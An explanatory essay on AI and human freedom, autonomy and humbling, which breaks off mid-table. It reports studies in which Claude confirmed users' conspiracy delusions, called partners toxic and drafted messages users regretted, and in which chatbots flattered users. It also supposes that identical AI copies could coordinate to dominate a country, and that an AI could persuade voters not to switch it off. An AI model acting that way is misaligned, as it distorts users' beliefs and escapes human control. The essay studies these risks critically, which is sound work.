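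Luck also uses parents as his example of rightful dominators. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' unchecked power over their children would sacrifice things that matter more, including good care and intimacy. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as good child-rearing allows, and Luck wants much the same for people under a superintelligence.

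Luck notes that someone might argue that humans aren't mature enough to govern themselves, though he doesn't claim that adults resemble children. The argument would be weak. Parents decide for a four-year-old because she can't yet understand what a road or a stranger might do to her, not because they are cleverer than she is. A man who understands his own finances keeps the right to manage them even if a Nobel prize-winning economist moves in next door. If the right to govern oneself requires only a minimum ability to direct one's life, much as John Rawls thought equality depends on a threshold, then a more capable neighbour doesn't push anyone below that minimum. Childhood also ends, and good parents help their children become independent, but nothing in Luck's account requires a superintelligence to prepare people for a time when they can overrule it.

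Adults sometimes accept being at another's mercy. A patient under anaesthetic can't control what the surgeon does, but she agreed to the operation, it lasts only a few hours, and the surgeon is accountable for any mistake. This supports Luck's general point that domination is sometimes permissible, but most of the conditions that make it permissible are ones a superintelligence might not meet.

Luck's proposal also leaves open who would certify that an AI was the right kind of dominator. Suppose one in ten candidate AIs is good in this sense, and examiners approve 99% of the good candidates but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they would approve 99 good ones and 45 bad ones. Nearly a third of the approved AIs would be bad, even though the examiners judge about 95% of candidates correctly. These mistakes would matter less if people could effectively withdraw their approval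 later, but then the AI would not dominate them, and they wouldn't need Luck's defence of domination. His defence therefore matters only when approval is irreversible, and that is also when mistakes would do the most harm.

He writes that he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and claims only that if its existence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. This narrower claim doesn't quite succeed either, because an act can be right and still involve a loss, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life.

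### Two islands

An example shows where theories of freedom disagree. Two islands each have a superintelligence that runs the power grid and the police but never interferes with anyone. The residents of one island can switch their AI off by a majority vote (the removable AI), while nobody can switch off the AI on the other island (the permanent AI).

If negative liberty means that only actual interference makes people less free, the residents of both islands are equally free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a subtler version in which the probability of interference counts too. (Pettit notes that they count only the removal of an option as interference, a narrower definition than his own.) On their view, a master reduces a slave's freedom to the extent that he is likely to stop the slave from doing things. The view can also cover combinations of actions. A slave may be able to go to market,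 and able to insult his master, but unable to do both if the insult would get him locked up. This explains much of what is wrong with having to please a powerful person, even if power by itself makes no one unfree.

Suppose each resident has 1,000 options in a year and interference would remove 400 of them. The permanent AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of interfering in any year. The removable AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance, because a majority might threaten to switch it off unless it bullies people they dislike. On average, a resident loses 0.04 options a year under the permanent AI and 0.4 under the removable one.

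| View | Permanent AI | Removable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only actual interference counts | Free | Equally free |
| Probability of interference counts (Carter and Kramer) | Slightly freer | Slightly less free |
| Unchecked power counts (Pettit) | Unfree | Freer, if the vote is an effective check |

Pettit distinguishes two reasons for concern when an agent could interfere with people: it might do so, and they are in its power. The first concern shrinks as interference becomes less likely, but the second remains however unlikely interference is. Republicans do take probability into account. Frank Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that institutions should make freedom from domination as probable as possible. But for republicans, a small chance of interference doesn't make the permanent AI's power acceptable.

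Many people would prefer the removable AI, but this doesn't prove Pettit right, because they may doubt the probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers were completely wrong and that either AI, once in place, would interfere every year. The removable AI would do so for only one year before the residents switched it off. Over 50 years, a resident would then lose about 202 options on average under the permanent AI and about 24 under the removable one. The removable AI is therefore much better even if we count only expected interference. To test whether power matters in itself, we have to assume we are certain that the permanent AI would never interfere. The preference for the removable AI then looks much less obvious.

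The vote may also provide less protection than it seems. If switching off the AI would shut down every hospital, the residents could hardly vote to do it. If the AI could persuade most of them of anything, it could persuade them to keep it. A majority might also keep an AI because it made life difficult for everyone else. As Sparks and Jayaram explain, Pettit therefore requires not only equal votes but also that individuals and minorities can contest decisions, and that decisions rest on reasons everyone can accept. Without such arrangements, an AI that could be voted out might free the majority but leave everyone else under the majority's power.

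### Whether a machine can be a social superior

Some of the discomfort with living under a superintelligence may be discomfort with ranking below it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that objections to domination are mostly objections to inferiority. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, Kolodny first considers people's claims to have their situation improved, for example by getting medical care, and their claims against invasion, such as assault. He then imagines an ideal state that satisfies all these claims and finds that its citizens could still object to some arrangements. He explains the remaining objection as a claim against being below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard, which includes respect and courtesy.

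Not every inequality of this kind is objectionable. A patient obeys her dentist for only half an hour, can switch to another dentist, and may serve with this one as an equal on the parish council. Kolodny calls such circumstances "tempering factors". For officials, they include having only the discretion the job requires and being subject to the equal influence of the people they govern.

On Kolodny's account, however, a superintelligence couldn't be anyone's superior. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, describes a claim against inferiority to "another natural individual". Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to one another. He has called ranking a person below a collective body a kind of category mistake. A citizen isn't the state's social inferior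 just because she is less powerful, though she may be the inferior of the people who run it.

If five executives owned a superintelligence and decided what it did, most other people would have strong grounds to object. The executives' power over them would be continuous and hard to escape, and they would have no influence over it. Giving citizens equal control of the AI might answer this objection without making the AI less capable.

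An AI that nobody controlled is a harder case for Kolodny. If it gave people everything they had a claim to, invaded nobody's body or property, and treated everyone alike, they would have none of his three kinds of complaint. Yet many people would object to living under it, just as they would object to a kind king. Either their objection makes sense against human rulers but is mistaken against a machine, or Kolodny is wrong that only a natural individual can be someone's superior.

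There is some reason to doubt that Kolodny's account of inferiority applies only among humans. Comparing a person's social standing with a company's makes little sense, because a company doesn't socialize or care whom it associates with. A superintelligence, however, might talk with people every day, expect gratitude, and have a court rise when it began to speak. If people bowed to it and it approved, the relationship would closely resemble those Kolodny condemns among humans. He traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, but this explains where the dislike came from and doesn't show which beings' superiority would justify it. There is less reason to extend the account to a machine with no social life of its own, and no reason to extend it to a machine merely because it beats people at chess.

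Sparks and Jayaram suggest another way people and their rulers can be unequal. Citizens can blame a judge for a cruel sentence, and she may feel the blame, which gives them some standing with her even though she has more power. They can criticise an automated sentencing program, but it makes no sense to resent it. Sparks and Jayaram note that this might not be true of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. If so, people could sensibly blame the kind of AI that could dominate them, though it might not care about being blamed.

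Pettit has a simpler explanation of what is wrong with living under an AI that nobody controls. Any agent with a will can dominate people, whether or not it outranks them and whether or not they notice. Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable. Strangers could always band together and overpower someone, so on Pettit's theory everyone seems to be under the power of countless possible groups. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that can interfere from the mere possibility of such an agent. In his example, racist customers in a café dominate someone who walks in only if each knows the others would back him in mocking her or telling her to leave.

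Suppose 10,000 AI systems each ran a small part of a country, and none was powerful enough to dominate it alone. On Pettit's account, they would come to dominate the country once they knew that they could act together. Human conspirators find it hard to be sure what the others will do, but identical copies of an AI might be able to predict this, so they could acquire power over people without exchanging a message.

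### Background rules and the leading role

People could control an AI and still lose their leading role in deciding what happens in the world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this loss, which differs from domination, in the blog post *Amputation of Destiny*. Residents of the island with the removable AI might keep full power to switch it off but leave it running because it makes better discoveries and negotiates better treaties than they do. They would be free in Pettit's sense, but everything future historians wrote about would be the AI's work.

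It is hard to say how much it should trouble people if an AI made all the important decisions. The people of Luxembourg don't expect to decide the course of the century, and they don't seem to mind. Hardly any individual has ever had a leading role in history. But a Luxembourger can still take part in events that other people direct, and may hope that a child from her town will change their course. Under such an AI, no human would have that chance. If people could switch it off, they could still choose between keeping this arrangement and giving up its benefits, but having that choice isn't the same as having something important to do.

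In another post, *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should set background rules rather than manage people's lives. If a woman opened a restaurant, for example, an AI that managed her life might quietly send her customers whenever business was slow. One that only set background rules might guarantee that she would never go hungry, but leave her to choose the menu and to close if people hated the food, so a full dining room would be her own doing.

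Such rules would probably help people direct their own lives. Lovett, whom Sparks and Jayaram quote, argues that even rules made by the powerful reduce domination if they are public and effective, because people then know what to expect and needn't curry favour. The restaurant owner could plan for next year without wondering whether the AI liked her. The rules would have to allow some real failures, though, because an AI that guaranteed that no business ever closed would have to manage all of them.

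Setting rules wouldn't answer Sparrow's objection, because the AI would still need the power to enforce them. An AI that could prevent every murder could prevent almost anything else, and it would be free to change the rules unless something stopped it. If people kept the authority to change the rules, they would be much freer in Pettit's sense. But they could also repeal a rule that protected somebody else, as the humans in Luck's story would surely have done before they attacked.

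## How people lose autonomy by handing over their judgement

A person can lose control of her life without anyone or anything having power over her. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant which flat to rent, then which job to take, and then whether to stay with her boyfriend. The advice is good each time, so she asks a little sooner the next. She can ignore it whenever she likes, but after ten years it may be unclear whether she has been running her own life.

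Whether people lose autonomy by handing their judgement to AI depends on what autonomy requires. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes authenticity from agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own, not the result of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means that she can act on them. This requires real options, which a prisoner lacks, and competence, which is the ability to understand a decision, reason about it and stick to what she decides. Prunkl warns that people could lose competence if they routinely leave social, medical and financial decisions to AI.

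Competence and authenticity can fail separately. An old man with dementia may still want, as he always has, to leave his house to his sister, but be unable to understand the will his lawyer drafts. His wish is authentic, but he isn't competent to carry it out. If an app spends a year showing a shrewd investor only flattering news about one company, he can still read a balance sheet, but his enthusiasm for the shares isn't authentic because the app created it.

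Everyone's values are shaped by outside influences, so authenticity can't require inventing them oneself. Prunkl draws on a test by the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is inauthentic if the person would feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. A woman may know exactly how her parents raised her to be Catholic and be glad they did. The investor would probably feel used if he found out how the app chose his news. Prunkl concludes that we can't tell whether an AI manipulates people just by watching people's behaviour, and that we have to give them a chance to reflect and then ask whether they endorse their decisions.

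### Delegating without giving anything up

Handing over a task needn't reduce a person's competence or authenticity. In an example from Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him and she knew what she was asking for. Prunkl thinks the same applies to delegating tasks to an AI.

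Sarah might have had no time to shop and so no real choice about asking. Prunkl replies that dependence isn't a loss of autonomy in itself. People depend on electricity and on one another, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. The test is whether the dependence is legitimate. Dependence can even make a person freer. Someone with poor sight who has an AI read her letters aloud no longer has to let a neighbour see her bank statements.

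Consent protects a person's autonomy less when the task they delegate is making a judgement. If Sarah asks John to buy food, she can look in the bag and see whether he chose well, but if she asks an AI which of her friends are good for her, she can check the answer only by using the judgement she wanted to avoid using. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, whom Prunkl cites, hold that people should be free to choose which decisions they delegate and able to take them back. But people who have stopped practising a kind of decision may no longer be good at making it, even if they keep the right to take it back.

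*When Autonomy Breaks* argues that people would hand over their decisions even to an AI that acted in their best interests, and would lose their autonomy by doing so. Once the AI decided better than they did, they would face a catch-22, because they could keep deciding for themselves only by accepting worse results. The paper compares this to putting the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who can't make decisions in their own interest.

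This is an exaggeration, like the comparison of adults to children, because a better adviser doesn't make anyone incapable of managing her own affairs. The argument also depends on our being able to rank the results of a decision without asking the person who makes it. We can do that for the dose of a drug, but much less so for the decision to have a third child, because part of what the parents want is to make the choice themselves.

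The argument is more convincing about ordinary practical decisions. If an AI chooses the right mortgage 95 times in 100 and its customers would do so 80 times, customers who decide for themselves will make 15 more mistakes in every 100 mortgages. Few people would accept that for the sake of autonomy, and for any single decision they would be right not to. But someone who reasons this way about her mortgage, her diet and her children's school can end up deferring to AI about almost everything without ever having decided to.

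### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values.

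In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might instead pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come before wildlife. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but, because she is short of time, submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express her view.

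To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a more powerful model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the ratings mostly measure a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the user showed signs of it, for example by acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

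| What the AI could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

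The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the column before it. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The risk was greatest when people asked about their own lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

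In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users who believed in a conspiracy against them that they were right, using words like "CONFIRMED". It also called people's partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote complete romantic messages for users with instructions on when to send them. Claude seldom made things up and more often agreed too readily with what users already believed. Users generally asked for these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I say", and rarely pushed back.

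One group of about 50 users sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, and many soon regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me", which is very close to Christman's idea of alienation. Their complaint must involve more than somebody else choosing the words, because a man who can't find words for a letter of condolence may ask an AI for a draft, recognise what he feels in it and sign it gladly. He has delegated the writing much as Sarah delegated her shopping.

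These percentages could easily be wrong. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this counts it as agreement when the model rated a conversation "severe" and a human rated it "moderate". Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors lower the figures. The first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who follow bad advice don't always come back to complain. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

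The study also covers only one company's product, and that company employed some of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be much higher or lower. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not see what happened to anyone over time. They would probably have missed the woman who asked about her flat, her job and her boyfriend, since each of her conversations might look like a sensible request for advice.

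### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline for all rated interactions. This was true of beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. Interactions in which users had actually adopted false beliefs also scored above the baseline. Those with signs of actually distorted value judgements or actions scored well below it. (The researchers found some actually distorted value judgements among the rated interactions, though they had found none in the December sample.)

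The low scores partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. Regret was one of the main signs that an action or value judgement had gone wrong, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Someone who sends her brother a cruel letter that an AI wrote, and never regrets it, isn't counted as a case. So the scores don't show that people can usually tell when an AI has led them to act against their values.

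People who hold a false belief think it is true. If an AI falsely persuades a woman that her colleagues are plotting against her, she has reason to be grateful for the warning. Her approval is therefore almost no evidence that the AI has served her well.

Users rated whole conversations, so their high scores may reflect the attention or the friendly tone rather than the distortion itself. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Some may also have a settled wish to defer to someone else's judgement, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and might endorse it on reflection. To find out, researchers would have to go back and ask them, as Prunkl recommends.

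The scores matter because AI companies use people's preferences in training. Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this encourages disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to choose among the answers. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so training on preferences didn't seem to cause or correct the problem in this test.

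The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued for several months, whereas an effect of the models alone should have appeared all at once. People also began to ask more about personal matters, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within the riskiest topics too.

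The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Perhaps more of them were vulnerable, or they had become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Better models could also have raised the share of ratings that concern troubling conversations, by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 2 of every 100 ratings concern troubling conversations and 50 are complaints about broken code. If the code improves and 40 of those complaints disappear, the troubling share rises from 2% to 3.3% even though nobody uses the assistant any differently. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed.

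### When losing a skill matters

People who rely on AI may also lose skills, but Sharma and colleagues don't regard every lost skill as disempowering. A sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately, recognise her values or act on them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible loss of skill among 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics. They examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma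 in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648).

These doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to such tools can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without them. If so, a doctor might recover quickly once she knew that the AI would not return.

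The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

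A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
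|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the beginners while they had it. Their higher detection rate afterwards came mostly from a change in who did the examinations. The three beginners with the lowest detection rates before AI was introduced did only 56 of the last 476 examinations, and the rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' detection rates changed very little. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the Norwegian researchers counted larger growths and took the AI away completely, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between using it and not using it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm that deskilling happens.

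Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If the same doctors gain 8.1 points with AI and lose 6 without it, patients benefit overall as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. After introducing AI, the Polish clinics used it in just over half of the examinations the researchers counted. Patients examined without AI would still do worse than before its introduction.

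None of this deprives the endoscopist of control over her own life, but the woman who asks an AI about her boyfriend may be losing the more important skill of working out what she wants. The philosopher Sasha Mudd argues in Prospect that learning is valuable apart from the knowledge it produces, because people who struggle with a question learn to tolerate uncertainty and examine their own prejudices. She expects AI's shortcuts to weaken people's capacity to learn. This is plausible, since most skills need practice, but how doctors look for polyps is poor evidence either way. The effect probably also depends on what people ask for. An assistant that asked the woman why she was unhappy could give her more practice than one that told her to leave.

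### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that a society can lose control of its future even if its members keep their competence and their own values. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, AI outcompetes people at more and more of the work that keeps the economy, culture and other social systems going, so people become less central to these systems and less able to keep them in line with human values. Douglas and his co-author David Duvenaud also worked on the study of Claude.

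Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses about 6% of its revenue, so it has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI then takes over most of the work and wage taxes fall to 5% of revenue, the same loss of workers costs the state only about 0.5%. Schools and clinics, once partly an investment in future taxpayers, become only an expense. Ministers may care about the public as much as before, but the state has lost most of its financial reason to look after them.

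People can hand over their judgement to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, so even owners who would prefer human managers have to replace theirs. *When Autonomy Breaks* adds that institutions would come to resist human decisions once they relied on faster and better ones from AI. For example, a hospital's insurer might refuse to cover a doctor who overruled the AI, however good her reasons.

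Sharma and colleagues think that the loss of individual autonomy could speed up this process. Before people have to compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Suppose an editor at one newspaper approves 200 AI-written articles a day, many of which she would never have chosen to write, while the staff of a rival paper write 20 of their own. If the first paper wins most of the readers, the news people read will reflect journalists' values less and less, even though a human approved every article.

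The best reason to doubt the argument is that institutions often serve people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all of these, not just show that AI is taking over the work.

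Oil-rich countries offer mixed evidence on whether people keep their influence when the state stops needing their work. Their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing wages, and several have remained authoritarian. Norway has also earned a great deal from oil for decades but remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people can keep their influence if strong institutions are in place beforehand.

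But Norway still needs people to run the state. A prime minister who ignored an election would need officials, judges and police officers to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, there might be nobody to refuse. Engineers could build the systems to disobey illegal orders, but then the public's rights would depend on nobody being able to alter the systems. This is a much more serious threat than lost tax revenue, because votes and laws protect people only if someone carries them out.

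People also need enough competence to use their rights. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI decide every claim and dismisses its caseworkers. Parliament could still vote to stop using the AI, but nobody at the office would know how to process a claim. The office could avoid this by having people decide a tenth of the claims to stay in practice. If it received 100,000 claims a year, and people got 6% wrong while the AI got 2% wrong, this would cause 400 extra mistakes a year. Some people would be left without money for rent as a result, and they might reasonably ask why the office hadn't let the AI decide their claims.

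## Whether being humbled by AI could be good

A caseworker who learns that an AI makes a third as many mistakes as she does may start checking her own decisions more carefully. She would lose some standing but become better at her job. Some people hope that the humbling Turing predicted would improve humanity in a similar way.

### Humbled and humiliated

In *Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (2017), Dennis Whitcomb and three other philosophers define intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Someone who owns a limitation tends to believe she has it, admit it, care about it, and regret it without becoming hostile. A doctor who knows she reads X-rays badly but keeps reading them alone isn't humble, because she doesn't take her limitation seriously. Making too much of one's limitations is servility.

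Being humbled does not always make a person humble. A pianist who hears a recording of herself for the first time may notice that her trills are uneven and practise them, or she may blame the microphone. If her teachers play the recording at a staff party for laughs, they humiliate her, even if she learns from it.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit proposed in *The Decent Society* (1996) that humiliation gives a person good reason to feel her self-respect injured. He also holds that only human beings can humiliate anyone, even if they don't intend to, so a landslide can ruin a farmer but can't humiliate him. On this view, a machine's superiority doesn't humiliate people by itself, but an employer could use it to humiliate them, for example by displaying each packer's speed beside the robot's on a canteen screen.

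### Freud's three blows and a fourth

In a 1917 essay, "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis", Freud described three injuries that science had done to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe. People had denied that animals could reason and had claimed divine descent for themselves, but Darwin showed that they are animals too. The third injury was Freud's own claim that much of the mind is unconscious, so the ego is not "master in its own house".

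Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr suggest in the magazine ERCIM News that AI may cause a fourth, "metaphysical" humiliation by ending people's claim to be the only intelligent, free and morally responsible beings. They call this hypothetical because AI may lack consciousness. They also think regulation and human-centred development could soften or prevent it. The earlier humiliations were different, because no regulation could have changed the fact that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

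Freud told the story as he did because he wanted to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis. Wounded pride was a convenient explanation because it let him treat disagreement as a symptom. People who doubt an AI company's claims may also be told that their pride is hurt. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the company is right.

The first blow, losing our place at the centre of the universe, may not have hurt much. In medieval cosmology the centre was also the lowest point, farthest from the heavens. Galileo wrote that the Earth is not where "the dull refuse of the universe" collects, and he seems to have thought this was good news. C. S. Lewis's *The Discarded Image* (1964) explains that medieval Christians also placed nine orders of angels above themselves. So people can live with the idea of superior minds, and pride in being the cleverest may be fairly recent. But the comparison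 is limited, because people regularly encounter AI on their phones, while hardly anyone expected to meet an angel.

The discoveries behind the three blows did a lot of good, but the injured pride may have contributed little to it. Darwin's theory helps doctors understand why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, even if it hasn't made the doctors humbler. The third blow seems to have changed behaviour least, since most of us still trust our own explanations of what we do. Freud's theories have fared badly, but in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed other evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their choices. In one study, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, and denied that its position had influenced them. People seem to have come through all three blows without becoming noticeably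 humbler.

### Whether people would see themselves more accurately

The earlier blows corrected mistakes. The Earth had never been at the centre, so people who accepted this gained a truer picture of their position. A superintelligence would instead make a true belief false, because until somebody builds one, people are right to think they are the most intelligent beings on Earth. People who then accepted their new rank would see their position accurately, but no more accurately than before.

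AI can still reveal mistakes about what human abilities consist of. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was shaken by EMI, a program that wrote music in the style of famous composers. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) how he told a room of Google engineers that such programs terrified him. He had thought of Chopin's music as the product of a deep inner life, yet a fairly simple program had produced something like it. If he had believed that only a mind with feelings could write such music, he was wrong. But EMI didn't show that Chopin had composed by equally simple means.

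Being outperformed can also make people's view of themselves less accurate. In the Cornell experiment in which losing to a robot hurt people's confidence, the task was to pick out the letter G from strings of letters for the chance of a prize, according to Inverse. A fast robot is no evidence that a person has become slower. (Participants also tried less hard against a faster robot, so some of them may have been right.)

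Go professionals learned from programs that beat them, partly because a program can show a player which move was the mistake. Most people instead ask a chatbot for help, and it often tells them that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared AI models' answers with people's judgements, using posts from an internet forum where writers ask whether they have behaved badly. When people had not endorsed what the writer did, the models endorsed it 51% of the time on average. The researchers also ran two experiments, one in which 804 people read about invented disputes and one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. The flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

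*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested whether a less flattering assistant would be more humbling. Participants discussed their opinions with an ordinary chatbot, an objective one, and two that flattered them mildly or strongly. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change didn't differ significantly between versions. But the odds that a discussion would lower someone's confidence were about five times as high with the objective chatbot as with the ordinary one (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). Participants also rated the objective chatbot lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. So engineers can build an assistant that sometimes makes people less sure of themselves, but a company that depends on satisfied customers has little reason to sell it.

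People also tend to overestimate how well they do when using AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that used logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, AI raised scores by about 3 points above a standard baseline, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Usually the people who do worst overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared, so higher scorers no longer judged their own performance more accurately.

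These studies suggest that AI didn't make people humbler, though they don't show that it made them vainer, since people overestimate themselves without it too. People working alone can judge their ability partly from what they produce, but a beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves, especially beginners.

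It seems to matter whether the machine is a rival or an assistant. Competing against the robot at Cornell lowered people's opinion of themselves, while getting help from the chatbots mostly did not. If superintelligence reaches most people as an obliging assistant, it could surpass them in everything without humbling them.

### Whether people would treat other beings better

People often justify how they treat animals by pointing out that animals are less intelligent. A superintelligence could use the same argument about people. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for a machine to farm humans just because it was more intelligent can't also hold that superior intelligence is enough to justify farming pigs.

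This is a good argument against one bad justification, but not against others. A farmer could say that people are above some threshold of moral status and pigs are below it, so neither his intelligence nor the machine's is relevant. Or he could simply prefer his own species. Either view might be wrong, but the existence of a cleverer machine wouldn't refute it.

Darwin's theory provides a rough test of whether being humbled makes people kinder, since it brought people down to the level of animals more directly than AI does. Accepting that we are related to animals made it easier to argue for treating them kindly, but it didn't make people kind. Britain had already passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and campaigners had founded the society that became the RSPCA in 1824, decades before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Darwin's theory may have strengthened later campaigns,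 such as the one that led to a law on animal experiments in 1876. But industrial farming grew enormously in the century after most biologists had accepted that humans and animals are related, and people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton also used ideas about heredity to found eugenics.

Being humbled by AI wouldn't obviously make people kinder to machines, either. In Wang's experiments, people who felt that AI threatened human identity denied its competence. Wounded pride could also give them a motive to deny that an AI could suffer, even if there were good evidence that it could.

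### Whether people would be kinder to one another

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if people faced a threat from another planet. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested a similar idea. They expected robots to make differences of race and religion look small, since Christians and Muslims, unlike robots, are both made of flesh and blood. They called the resulting sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism".

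Before running five experiments, the researchers surveyed 181 people and found that those who were more anxious about robots were somewhat less prejudiced against other human groups.

| Participants | How the researchers brought robots to mind | Result |
|---|---|---|
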